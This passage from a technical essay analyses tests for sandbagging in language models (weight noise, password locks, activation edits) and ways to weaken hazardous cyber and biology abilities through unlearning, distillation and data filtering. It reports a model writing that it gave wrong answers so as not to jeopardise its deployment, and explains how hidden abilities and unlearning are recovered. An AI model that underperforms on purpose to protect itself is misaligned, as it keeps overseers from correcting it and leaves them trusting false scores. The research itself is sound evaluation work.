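
The results also don't depend on picking the best of five sweeps. In 82% of cases, a single sweep of a sandbagging model gave a higher ratio than the highest one recorded for the ordinary version, though the single-sweep ratio is still the maximum over all the noise levels in that sweep.

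### Scores below the guessing level

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that deliberately avoids the right option can score close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Noise that merely scrambles its answers will therefore raise its score without making it any better at choosing the right option.

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, show that capable models can score far below chance when told to underperform. They told Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%, at a given percentage of their ability. When asked for 60%, both still scored above 90%. When asked for 40%, Opus 5 fell to 22.4% and Gemini to 12.8%, and at the lowest settings both scored 1.2%. If noise made a model that scores 1.2% guess at random instead, its improvement ratio would be about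 21, twice the largest value Tice and colleagues report.

A model that scores far below guessing is suspicious even without a noise test. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, describes how neuropsychologists use the same sign to identify people who fake memory loss. Such a low score is evidence that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them.

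This explanation fits some of Tice and colleagues' models better than others. They told the Phi-3 models to get the vast majority of questions wrong, and then to answer the next question incorrectly. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 on AI2 could mean a rise from 7% to 72%, which would be a real recovery, or a rise from 2.4% to 25%, which the model could achieve by guessing. The ratio is the same in both cases, so researchers who use it should also report the two scores.

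Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were instead told to get about three-quarters of the answers wrong, which on a four-option test means scoring 25%, the same as guessing. If they had complied exactly, scrambling their answers would not have changed their scores. But if Mistral-7B got more answers wrong than instructed and scored 10% on WMDP, guessing alone would be enough to produce its ratio on that test.

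Cacioli's experiment suggests that Llama-3-8B doesn't overshoot in this way. Llama scored 38.0% on 2,000 questions with ten options each, and 21.7% when told to sandbag. That is still about twice the 10% expected from guessing, so scrambling the sandbagged answers would have *lowered* the score. The answers had mostly shifted towards certain positions in the list. Llama chose option E about half the time, even after Cacioli rotated the options, and its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. The questions and instructions differed from Tice and colleagues', but the result makes guessing a less likely explanation for their Llama ratios.

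Tice and colleagues' check on prompt length provides further evidence. They told Llama-3-8B to get at most *x*% of the AI2 questions right, for ten values of *x*, and Llama adjusted its score accordingly. Its full score was about 75%. For every *x* below 70, noise raised the score by more than 10%. Several of these targets must have been well above the 25% expected from random answers, so answering at random would have lowered the score. The gain was also larger than the ordinary model's 3% on this test.

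### Arithmetic without a guessing floor

GSM8K requires the model to write out a number, so random answers would almost never be right. Guessing therefore can't explain any score increases in the last four rows of the table, although those results vary in strength.

For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the ordinary and sandbagging prompts asked for the answer in different formats, so part of the gain could come from a change in formatting. Formatting changes accounted for much of the improvement that Gan and Isola found in ordinary models under noise. Llama's ratio was also 1.14 under the ordinary prompt, the highest for any model that wasn't sandbagging. Tice and colleagues attribute false positives in this test to the small number of questions.

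The prompts for the locked DeepSeek model were identical except for the password. The model's ratio of 5.0 implies that it scored at most 20% without noise. That ratio could mean a rise from 2% to 10%, much of which luck could account for, or a rise from 15% to 75%.

It is unclear how precise this ratio is. Tice and colleagues give its standard error as 1.67 and report a significant difference from the unlocked model (*p* = 0.008). But with five tests per condition, that standard error would give a *p* of about 0.075, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. If 1.67 is the standard deviation instead, *p* is about 0.006, close to the reported value. The stated errors and *p*-values for the other two models with 7–8 billion weights disagree in the same way on GSM8K, but those in the multiple-choice rows that can be checked are consistent.

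Noise also worked least often on GSM8K, where a single sweep beat the best ordinary ratio in 58% of cases, compared with 79% to 96% on AI2, MMLU and WMDP. Guessing may have contributed to the higher success rates on the multiple-choice tests. GSM8K also requires a longer chain of correct steps, which could have made the skill easier to damage.

Mistral Large gives the strongest result. If noise had no effect and each problem had a two-thirds chance of being solved, a copy would solve all 30 with probability (2/3)<sup>30</sup>, or about 1 in 190,000. Unequal difficulty would make this less likely. The chance of at least one perfect score among 500 copies is below 0.3%, but two copies got one. The control's ratio of 1.08 implies that the model could solve about 90% of the problems or slightly more when the notes contained no reason to fail.

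Mistral Large's written reasoning is consistent with the scores. Without noise, the model sometimes explained that it would give a wrong answer because a correct one might jeopardise its deployment. The two noised copies with perfect scores never mentioned the notes. They may just have paid less attention to that distracting part of the prompt, but either way an examiner learns that the model can do the arithmetic.

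Although the model wasn't instructed to sandbag, the experiment was somewhat artificial because Tice and colleagues wrote the model's earlier turns so that it always read the notes. Even without noise, deleting a remark that someone was monitoring the answers restored full performance. The model also sandbagged poorly, scoring 66.6% when the notes set a limit of 5%.

### Noise against fine-tuned locks

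Results for models *trained* to hide something are much weaker. Noise in the activations of a single layer failed to unlock a password-locked maths model built to Greenblatt and colleagues' design. On 32 problems, the noise brought no improvement when the model always chose its most probable token. When the model sampled from its token probabilities, the best of 100 noise vectors gave only a small gain. Adding noise during reinforcement learning, in the hope of producing a few good answers to train on, did not help either.

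With the password in the prompt, the same model tolerated noise well until it became large, so both the skill and the password lock were robust to noise. This seems to conflict with the ratio of 5.0 for the locked DeepSeek model. However, the noise was different, since Tice and colleagues altered weights throughout the network, and the problems came from MATH, which is harder than GSM8K. The two results may also be closer than the ratio suggests, because a locked model's baseline is so low.

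Noise has also done little to make a model disclose a hidden goal. Researchers trained a model to pursue such a goal without revealing it, then asked it about its odd behaviour. Without noise, the model disclosed the goal in 0.1–0.2% of its answers. The rate rose to about 0.7% at the best noise strength tested, with the same random vector added to the activations at every token. The improvement ratio was roughly 5, as high as for the locked DeepSeek model, but more than 99% of the answers still did not disclose the goal. Noise might more easily disrupt a model that keeps a secret by reasoning about it, since this one was specifically trained against disclosure.

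*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic test on fine-tuned models. In an exercise at AISI, one team produced five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify the sandbagging ones. Taylor and colleagues tried noise only afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They added low-rank noise to two password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B and measured the best score over all noise levels and seeds.

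The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.018), but the ratios varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.08. If both sets of ratios were Gaussian, a cut-off halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the sandbagging cases and wrongly flag about 36% of the non-sandbagging cases.

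The low-rank noise probably does not explain why the models fine-tuned to be password-locked responded less. When Taylor and colleagues used it on models instructed to sandbag, they found ratios of about 2, in line with many of Tice and colleagues' results. One of the password-locked models reached a ratio of 1.25 on two tests, but its score often rose under noise even when the prompt included the password.

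Taylor and colleagues suggest that noise detects any underperformance, deliberate or not. To check this, they measured how far each fine-tuned model had fallen below the original Llama on each task. Larger falls went with larger improvement ratios (*r* = 0.74), and the pattern was similar with and without the password. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the baseline is the denominator of the ratio, so a low baseline increases both the ratio and the measured fall. Their conclusion is still plausible because the unlocked models also improved.

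In the same exercise, fine-tuning worked much better than noise for finding out what a model can do. Training on one correct answer from a task fully restored the sandbagging models' performance on that task. It was less useful for proving sandbagging, because it sometimes raised honest models' scores too, in one case by 10 percentage points.

### Is the hiding more fragile than the skill?

Tice and colleagues hypothesize that they got these results because noise disrupts the mechanism that makes the model underperform but leaves the skill partly intact. This would be uneven collapse, as described in the first section, since the mechanism for hiding the skill would fail at a lower noise level than the skill.

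A small calculation shows what this requires. Suppose that at dose *d* the skill still works with probability *s* and the hiding rule with probability *r*, independently of each other. On a free-response test, the model gives the right answer only if the skill works and the rule has failed, so its accuracy is

$$A = s\,(1-r)$$

Let both probabilities follow the four-parameter logistic, with a ceiling of 1, a floor of 0 and the same slope *h*, and with midpoints *m<sub>s</sub>* for the skill and *m<sub>r</sub>* for the rule. Accuracy is zero without noise, rises to a peak at the dose √(*m<sub>s</sub>m<sub>r</sub>*), and then falls again. The height of the peak is

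$$A_{\max} = \left(\frac{K}{1+K}\right)^{2}, \qquad K = \left(\frac{m_s}{m_r}\right)^{h/2}$$

For a slope of 4, this gives:

| Skill's midpoint relative to the rule's | Highest accuracy under noise |
|---|---|
| Half | 4% |
| Equal | 25% |
| Twice | 64% |
| Four times | 89% |

The score rises even if the rule withstands noise better than the skill does, because in a few cases the noise breaks the rule and spares the skill. Selecting the best of many copies would raise the peak further. A modest improvement therefore doesn't prove that the rule is more fragile than the skill. A near-complete recovery like Mistral Large's suggests a wide gap between the midpoints, while the small gains in Taylor and colleagues' models suggest that the gap was narrow or reversed.

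The difference between prompted and fine-tuned models may come from how they sandbag. A model following an instruction to fail has to keep applying it and override the answer it would otherwise give. Mistral Large sometimes wrote out the reasoning for doing this, and a disturbance at any step could stop it. A model fine-tuned to perform poorly without a password may instead give a poor answer as its trained response, with no separate decision for noise to disrupt. If this is right, noise is best suited to detecting sandbagging that a model decides on during the test, and least suited to detecting a lock that a developer deliberately trained into it.

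The high ratios for the locked models in Tice and colleagues' table are the main evidence against this account. But one of those tests was multiple-choice, and if the locked model had scored 8%, guessing alone would be enough to produce the ratio of 3.12. The other test has the uncertain baseline discussed above.

Some capability reductions produced by fine-tuning are simple enough to undo. Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a weaker model. Its score on four-option questions fell largely because the training made it more likely to answer D, whatever the question. At one setting it scored 52.6%, down from 90%. When they estimated the average shift in each letter's logit and subtracted it on new questions, the score rose to 73.2%, recovering over half of the loss. If small weight noise acts mainly by shifting logits, as Dufour and colleagues' results indicate, some random draws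 of noise could partly cancel this kind of bias. That would reveal ability the training had hidden, but it wouldn't help with a model whose ability was hidden in a different way.

Fornasiere and colleagues found that models can recognise noise in their activations, so a score might also rise because the model is reacting to the noise.

### Where a lock sits in the network

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, looked inside sandbagging models for the mechanism that hides their capability. They made 48 models from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using four kinds of lock: an instruction in the prompt, a fine-tuned password lock, a lock trained by reinforcement learning, and circuit breaking, which retrains the model to push its internal activations away from their original values.

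In this account, early layers detect the condition for sandbagging and write a signal to fail along one direction in the activations. A later layer reads this signal and uses it to determine the answer. Resetting the signal to the value it has when the model answers honestly should therefore work only between the last layer that writes it and the first layer that reads it.

Tan and colleagues tested this by changing the activations along that direction at one layer, without changing the weights. They measured recovery as the share of the gap between sandbagging and honest accuracy that the edit closed. Across the first three kinds of lock, the edit recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96%. The best layer for the edit was typically just after the layer that wrote the signal most strongly (*r* = 0.84).

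This is good evidence that hiding and skill are separate in these models, since the researchers could switch off the hiding and keep almost all of the skill. It is weaker evidence that *random* noise can easily disrupt the hiding. In a network with 4,096 activation dimensions, such as Llama-3-8B, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. Most of the noise therefore lies outside the signal's direction, and noise strong enough to reverse the signal may also harm the skill. Targeted edits avoid this problem, which is also why vectors found by optimisation can succeed where random ones fail. One such vector raised a password-locked maths model's score from 3% to 23%.

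The single-layer edit fell short on the circuit-broken lock in all 15 runs, with a median recovery of 5% or less for each model. This lock's training had changed the activations as a whole over many layers, so there was no single signal to reset. The edit also fell short in five of the other runs, and in one fine-tuned Mistral-7B model, editing every layer in the tested range recovered only 16% of the gap.

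The circuit-broken models still had the ability. Tan and colleagues fully restored it by saving the keys and values that a password produces in the model's attention layers and inserting them while the model processed a prompt without a password. A wrong password in the same format worked about as well as the right one, but leaving out the marks around it reduced recovery to 60–70%. An examiner who tried only the single-layer edit would have found almost no improvement, even though the model had kept its full ability.

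## Weakening one capability and sparing the rest

A single dose-response curve can't show whether an intervention has weakened a hazardous ability and spared the rest, because a model that has lost its hacking skill may have lost its programming skill too. The developer needs one curve for the hazardous ability and another for useful work, and a range of doses at which the hazardous ability is low but performance on useful work is still high.

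### Two curves and the gap between them

Suppose a hazardous ability *H* and a useful ability *U*, each measured as a share of its original level, fall with the dose *d* as follows:

$$H(d)=\frac{1}{1+(d/2)^4},\qquad U(d)=\frac{1}{1+(d/6)^4}$$

Both abilities follow four-parameter curves with a ceiling of 1, a floor of 0 and a slope of 4. The midpoint is at a dose of 2 for the hazardous ability and 6 for the useful one. The table also shows the hazardous ability with its midpoint moved to 3.2.

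| Dose | Hazardous, midpoint 2 | Hazardous, midpoint 3.2 | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 87% | 99% |
| 3 | 16% | 56% | 94% |
| 4 | 6% | 29% | 84% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 14% | 67% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 7% | 50% |

With the original midpoints, a dose of 4 leaves 6% of the hazardous ability and 84% of the useful one, which looks like a success. If the developer accepts at most 10% of the hazardous ability and requires at least 80% of the useful one, any dose between 3.46 and 4.24 meets both requirements.

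Whether such a range exists depends on the slope and on how far apart the midpoints are. If both curves have slope *h*, and the developer wants at most a share *a* of the hazardous ability and at least a share *b* of the useful one, the midpoints must satisfy

$$\frac{m_U}{m_H}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}\right)^{1/h}$$

For *a* = 10% and *b* = 80%, the useful ability's midpoint must be at least 6 times the hazardous one's if *h* is 2, 2.4 times if *h* is 4, and 1.6 times if *h* is 8. Steep curves help here because the hazardous ability can be almost gone before the useful one starts to fall, although they are a nuisance when a developer aims for the middle of one.

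### A safety margin

The ratio in the example is 3, only slightly above the required 2.4, so the plan has little margin for error. Midpoints can move between settings, as they did between chat and agent work in Pinto's steering experiments. If a new setting moves the hazardous midpoint from 2 to 3.2, a dose of 4 leaves 29% of the hazardous ability, nearly five times what the developer measured. Reducing it to 10% would take a dose of 5.5, which leaves only 58% of the useful ability.

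Toxicologists have a standard way to allow for part of this uncertainty when they set exposure limits for people from animal experiments. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) recommends fitting a curve to the measured responses and estimating the benchmark dose, the dose at which harm has increased by a chosen amount, often 10%. The agency then bases the limit on the lower end of that dose's confidence interval (the BMDL) instead of the estimate itself. A small or noisy experiment gives a wider interval and so a stricter limit.

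For a milder variant, the dose should stay below the lowest plausible value of the dose that reduces the useful ability to 80%, and above the highest plausible value of the dose that reduces the hazardous ability to 10%. In the example, the estimates of these two doses are 4.24 and 3.46, respectively. If each could be wrong by 10%, the dose would have to fall between 3.81 and 3.82, which leaves practically a single choice. If each could be wrong by 15%, no dose would meet both conditions.

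A confidence interval covers chance variation within an experiment but not a change of setting. Toxicologists therefore divide the limit by further factors, commonly 10 for differences between animals and humans and another 10 for differences among people. A developer can't do the same, because raising the dose tenfold from 3.46 to be sure of suppressing the hazardous ability would leave less than 0.1% of the useful one. It would be more practical to measure the curve for the hazardous ability in several settings, with different languages, tools and token budgets, and set the dose by the highest midpoint. If too little useful ability remains at that dose, the intervention isn't selective enough.

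### Claude Opus 4.7: a reduction or a smaller gain?

Released models give a rough idea of whether developers can create such a gap in practice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it reported a notable improvement over Opus 4.6 in software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. It said only that it had experimented with reducing the model's cyber capabilities, and its announcement does not give the method or the size of any effect. The Decoder described this as deliberate throttling, but the experiments may not have worked.

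Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.6 on cyber tests. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, summarises the figures from the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its capabilities and safety. Both models scored 96% on Cybench. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw in real software from a description, Opus 4.7 scored 73% and Opus 4.6 scored 74%. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. On a test of building attacks on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.7 fully succeeded in 1.2% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%, or about three and two trials out of 250.

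Partial success on the Firefox test rose from 22.8% in Opus 4.6 to 45.2% in Opus 4.7, according to thezvi. Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.8 gives a lower figure for Opus 4.7, 35.2%, even though that figure includes full successes as well. By either figure, Opus 4.7 got further than Opus 4.6.

The other scores could hardly have shown a moderate reduction, because both models were close to the maximum on Cybench, at 96%, and close to zero on full Firefox attacks. Epoch AI describes the same difficulty with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored similarly on nearly saturated tests despite a large difference in their ability to develop exploits (working attacks that use a software flaw). The partial Firefox score, which had the most room to rise or fall, went up.

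Opus 4.7's programming improved while most of its cyber scores stayed flat. The attempted reduction may therefore have limited its cyber gains, but the evidence is equally consistent with the attempt having had no effect. To distinguish these explanations, Anthropic would have to publish scores for a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, the kind of comparison Moonshot made for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mythos Preview can't serve as that copy because it is a stronger model in general. It scored 83% on CyberGym and built full attacks in about 71% of the Firefox trials, but Anthropic (2026) also reports a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks.

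### Claude Opus 5: leaving out cyber training

*Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) states that Anthropic intentionally avoided training its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 confirms that the company did not deliberately train that model on cybersecurity tasks. This measure is narrower than removing all material about hacking, because the model still learned from public web pages, many of which discuss software flaws.

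The table gives results with all safeguards off. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 flags for steps towards a complete attack. In OSS-Fuzz, a model must find a flaw in open-source software by itself and then turn it into an exploit. Anthropic ran some ExploitBench tests with three trials per flaw and others with five. Opus 4.8, the only model tested both ways, scored 5.45 and 5.56, so the number of trials hardly matters.

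| Model | ExploitBench flags | Firefox, full attack | Firefox, at least partial | OSS-Fuzz, any success | OSS-Fuzz, full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 3.7 | 1.2% | 35.2% | – | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.8% | 68.8% | 38.5% | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 9.9 | 70.8% | 86.8% | 76.7% | 12 |
| Opus 5 | 10.1 | 52.4% | 87.2% | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 10.8 | 88.4% | 90.0% | 80% | 13 |

Cyber skill grew over three Opus models even though the last two had no cyber training. The share of Firefox trials that ended in a full attack rose from 1.2% to 8.8% to 52.4%. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release in April because of its cyber abilities. Anthropic attributes the growth to the model becoming more capable in general.

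The omission may still have opened a gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. Opus 5 found flaws in OSS-Fuzz about as often as Mythos 5 did, but completed 4 exploits where Mythos 5 completed 13. On Firefox, 60% of Opus 5's trials with any success went on to a full attack, compared with 98% for Mythos 5. OSS-Fuzz is the better evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws, because the model has to find them itself. Anthropic also counts the partial Firefox scores as evidence of this, but that test supplies the crashes, so a partial success measures an early stage of exploitation.

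Opus 5's performance on useful work did not suffer to the same extent. On Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering, it beat every other model and more than doubled the performance of Opus 4.8. On many other tests, Anthropic found it comparable to Mythos 5 or better. Opus 5 is similarly useful but worse at writing exploits, as a milder variant should be. But the two are separate models that may differ in much besides cyber training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap in exploit writing came from omitting that training.

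Opus 5 also nearly matches the Mythos models on other kinds of attack. AISI tested an early version of it on simulated computer networks, with 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed the full attack on a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. AISI judged all three similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once inside them. But on CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, Opus 5 scored 33.7%, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5.

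The overlap between hacking and programming probably explains part of this pattern. Programmers have to find bugs before they can fix them, so a model trained to program well also learns to find security flaws. The curves for these two abilities may be nearly identical, in which case no dose of this kind can weaken one and spare the other. Turning a flaw into an exploit takes techniques that ordinary programmers rarely need, so a larger gap is possible there. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, so that gap has lasted at least until the next release.

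As with a token cap, a developer can't choose the intervention's strength once and keep it for later models. Withholding cyber tasks has the same nominal strength in every model, but each new model starts with higher general capability and reaches a higher cyber score.

### Suppressed and absent abilities

Anthropic has reported much larger reductions from filters than from training. It says that with the safeguards on, Opus 4.8's success rate on CyberGym fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, Opus 4.7's fell from 73.1% to 7.1%, and both models scored zero on the Firefox test. The filters are classifiers that read the model's internal activations and block requests without changing the model. Security professionals approved by Anthropic can have some of these blocks removed, which gives them access to the blocked capability.

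An ability is suppressed if it is still in the weights but something else, such as a filter, an instruction in the prompt or a trained habit, keeps it from showing. It is absent if the weights do not contain it and the model would have to learn it from scratch. A model can also be in between, lacking the finished skill but having most of its components.

Suppressing an ability well is nearly as effective as removing it when customers can reach the model only through its developer's servers. But anyone with the weights can leave out the filters and fine-tune, quantize or edit the model, so a milder version with public weights has to lack the ability, or at least make it hard to restore.

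### Unlearning, and how rounding can reverse it

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. The developer trains the model to do badly on texts about the unwanted subject and, usually, to keep its performance on other texts. The dose is the amount of this training, which depends on the number and size of the steps and the weight given to forgetting. The developer again tracks two curves, one for the knowledge to remove and one for everything else.

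*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary 4-bit quantization can reverse much of a model's unlearning. With unlearning methods that try to protect useful abilities, models at full precision kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten. After quantization, they kept 83%. A user who quantizes a model only to save memory could therefore restore much of that knowledge by accident.

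Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small weight changes that unlearning makes when it also protects useful abilities. The original weight and the unlearned one then often round to the same value. In the earlier rounding example, where the weights ran from −0.1 to 0.1, the 4-bit step was 0.0133. If unlearning moves each weight by 0.001, about 92.5% of the weights round to the value they would have had without unlearning. At 8 bits the step is 0.0008, so every one of these weights rounds to a different value. This fits the finding that 8-bit rounding brought back far less.

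The same arithmetic shows that the explanation is incomplete. The 7.5% of weights that round to a different value each move a full step, about 13 times as far as unlearning had moved them. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding values, the average shift is still exactly 0.001. Rounding therefore preserves the average change but concentrates it in a few weights, and it adds a large error to all of them. That error may disrupt the unlearning before it disrupts the knowledge, just as weight noise disrupted sandbagging before capability in Tice and colleagues' models that sandbagged on instruction. Adding Gaussian noise of the same size to an unlearned model would help to test this. If the knowledge came back just as strongly, the recovery would depend on the size of the error rather than on the rounding grid.

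On either account, a small change to the weights spares useful abilities but is easy to undo, while a large one lasts longer but damages more of those abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed taking larger training steps but applying them only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This makes the change big enough to survive rounding while limiting where it can do harm.

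Quantization is a weak test of unlearning, however, because someone with the weights can also train them. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. The relationship between the strength of unlearning and the capability lost may therefore look very different after a few minutes of fine-tuning.

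### Noise before distillation

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for this weakness and a way round it. Lee and colleagues first trained one model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material, which gave it an ideal target to match. The imitating model still regained the unwanted ability after a little fine-tuning. It had learned to act as if it lacked the ability but still had it, much like the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues.

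The outcome changed when the imitating model started from random weights. Distillation trains a new "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and it passes on only the abilities that appear in those outputs. The unwanted ability doesn't appear in the outputs of an unlearned teacher, and a student that starts from random weights has no hidden copy of it.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. They unlearn the ability in the usual way, damage a copy of the resulting model with noise, and then train the damaged copy to reproduce the undamaged model's outputs. The damaged weights are

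$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where θ is the list of weights after unlearning, *N* is random noise like that used to start the training of a new network, and β sets the noise's scale. The dose is α. At α = 0 the copy is undamaged and the hidden ability survives. At α = 1 nothing is left of the old weights, and the student has to learn everything again. In between, each weight keeps a share 1 − α of its old value.

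Weight noise harms useful and hazardous abilities alike, which is an advantage here because it also damages abilities that the model isn't showing. Training with the teacher then restores the useful abilities but not the hazardous one. More noise destroys more of the hidden abilities but takes more training to repair, so a developer can trade computation for durability by choosing α.

Lee and colleagues tested this mainly on small artificial problems, such as removing one language or some kinds of arithmetic from a model while keeping others. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted fine-tuning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. Producing this model took 60–80% of the computation needed for that retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the original training data. They also made unlearning more durable on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge.

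For a large commercial model, 60–80% of a new training run would still be extremely expensive, so a developer might prefer less noise and weaker protection. Lee and colleagues also aimed to remove abilities completely. Weakening a hazardous ability instead would require a teacher that shows it at a chosen intermediate level, and a student that copies this level and doesn't exceed it after fine-tuning. Distillation should let the student copy the level, since students copy partial skills too. It is doubtful that the student would stay there after fine-tuning, because a student that has learned half of a skill needs less training to learn the rest.

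### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep unwanted knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used automatic filters to remove texts related to biological threats, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models had little knowledge of these threats and no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

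They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Filtering the training data made the models substantially more resistant to this attack, outperforming existing methods applied after training by more than a factor of ten. By comparison, unlearning was reversed in 16 steps, though the two studies used different models and attacks. The resistance has limits, because an attacker with enough of the right text can still teach the model what the developer filtered out.

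Here the dose is the strictness of the filter, which a developer can vary by changing how suspicious a text must be to be removed. Measuring a full curve takes a lot of compute, because each dose requires training a new model from scratch. A developer could measure the curve on small models and use it to choose the filter for a large one, but the curve may not carry over, because larger models can learn more from the few relevant texts that the filter misses.

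Filtering probably works better against dangerous biology knowledge than against hacking. Much of the danger in biology comes from specific facts and procedures, which a model can't easily work out from ordinary text. Hacking depends more on skills also used in programming, and Anthropic's experience with Opus 5 suggests that a model can acquire many of them without training aimed at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a high exploit score even after Moonshot's filtering, which fits this pattern.

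As with pruned models, a user can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information provided this way, for example by a search tool. A test that gives a model only the questions will therefore make it look safer than it would be with access to a library.

### Which tests tell them apart

To test whether an ability is suppressed or absent, researchers need to try restoring it by a method that couldn't have taught it. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples meets this condition well. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method, on 10 unrelated examples and recovered most of their hazardous abilities. The examples contained nothing hazardous, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights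 after unlearning. Recovery under noise, rounding or an edit to a single layer supports the same conclusion, provided the score rises well above guessing.

An examiner can also fine-tune the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, chose facts that nobody could guess from one another, so training on some could not teach the rest. For knowledge from a model's original training, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the model's accuracy before unlearning.

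The method works less well for skills. A model fine-tuned on some hacking tasks may get better at others because it has learned a general technique, and an examiner can't tell this from the return of an old skill. Here the examiner needs a control, a similar model that never had the skill, and should compare how much training each of them requires. Psychologists have measured human memory in this way since Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 calculated the "savings" when people relearned something they could no longer recall:

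$$\text{savings} = 1-\frac{n_{\text{weakened}}}{n_{\text{control}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples each model needs to reach a chosen score. If the weakened model needs 200 and the control needs 5,000, the savings are 96%, and most of the ability was still there. If both need about 5,000, the savings are close to zero.

A failed attempt at recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, as the failed single-layer edits in Tan and colleagues' circuit-broken models showed. Anyone claiming that an ability is absent should therefore try several methods and report how much effort went into each. The comparison with a control gives the clearest answer but is the hardest to obtain for large models, because it requires training a second model of the same size without the hazardous material.
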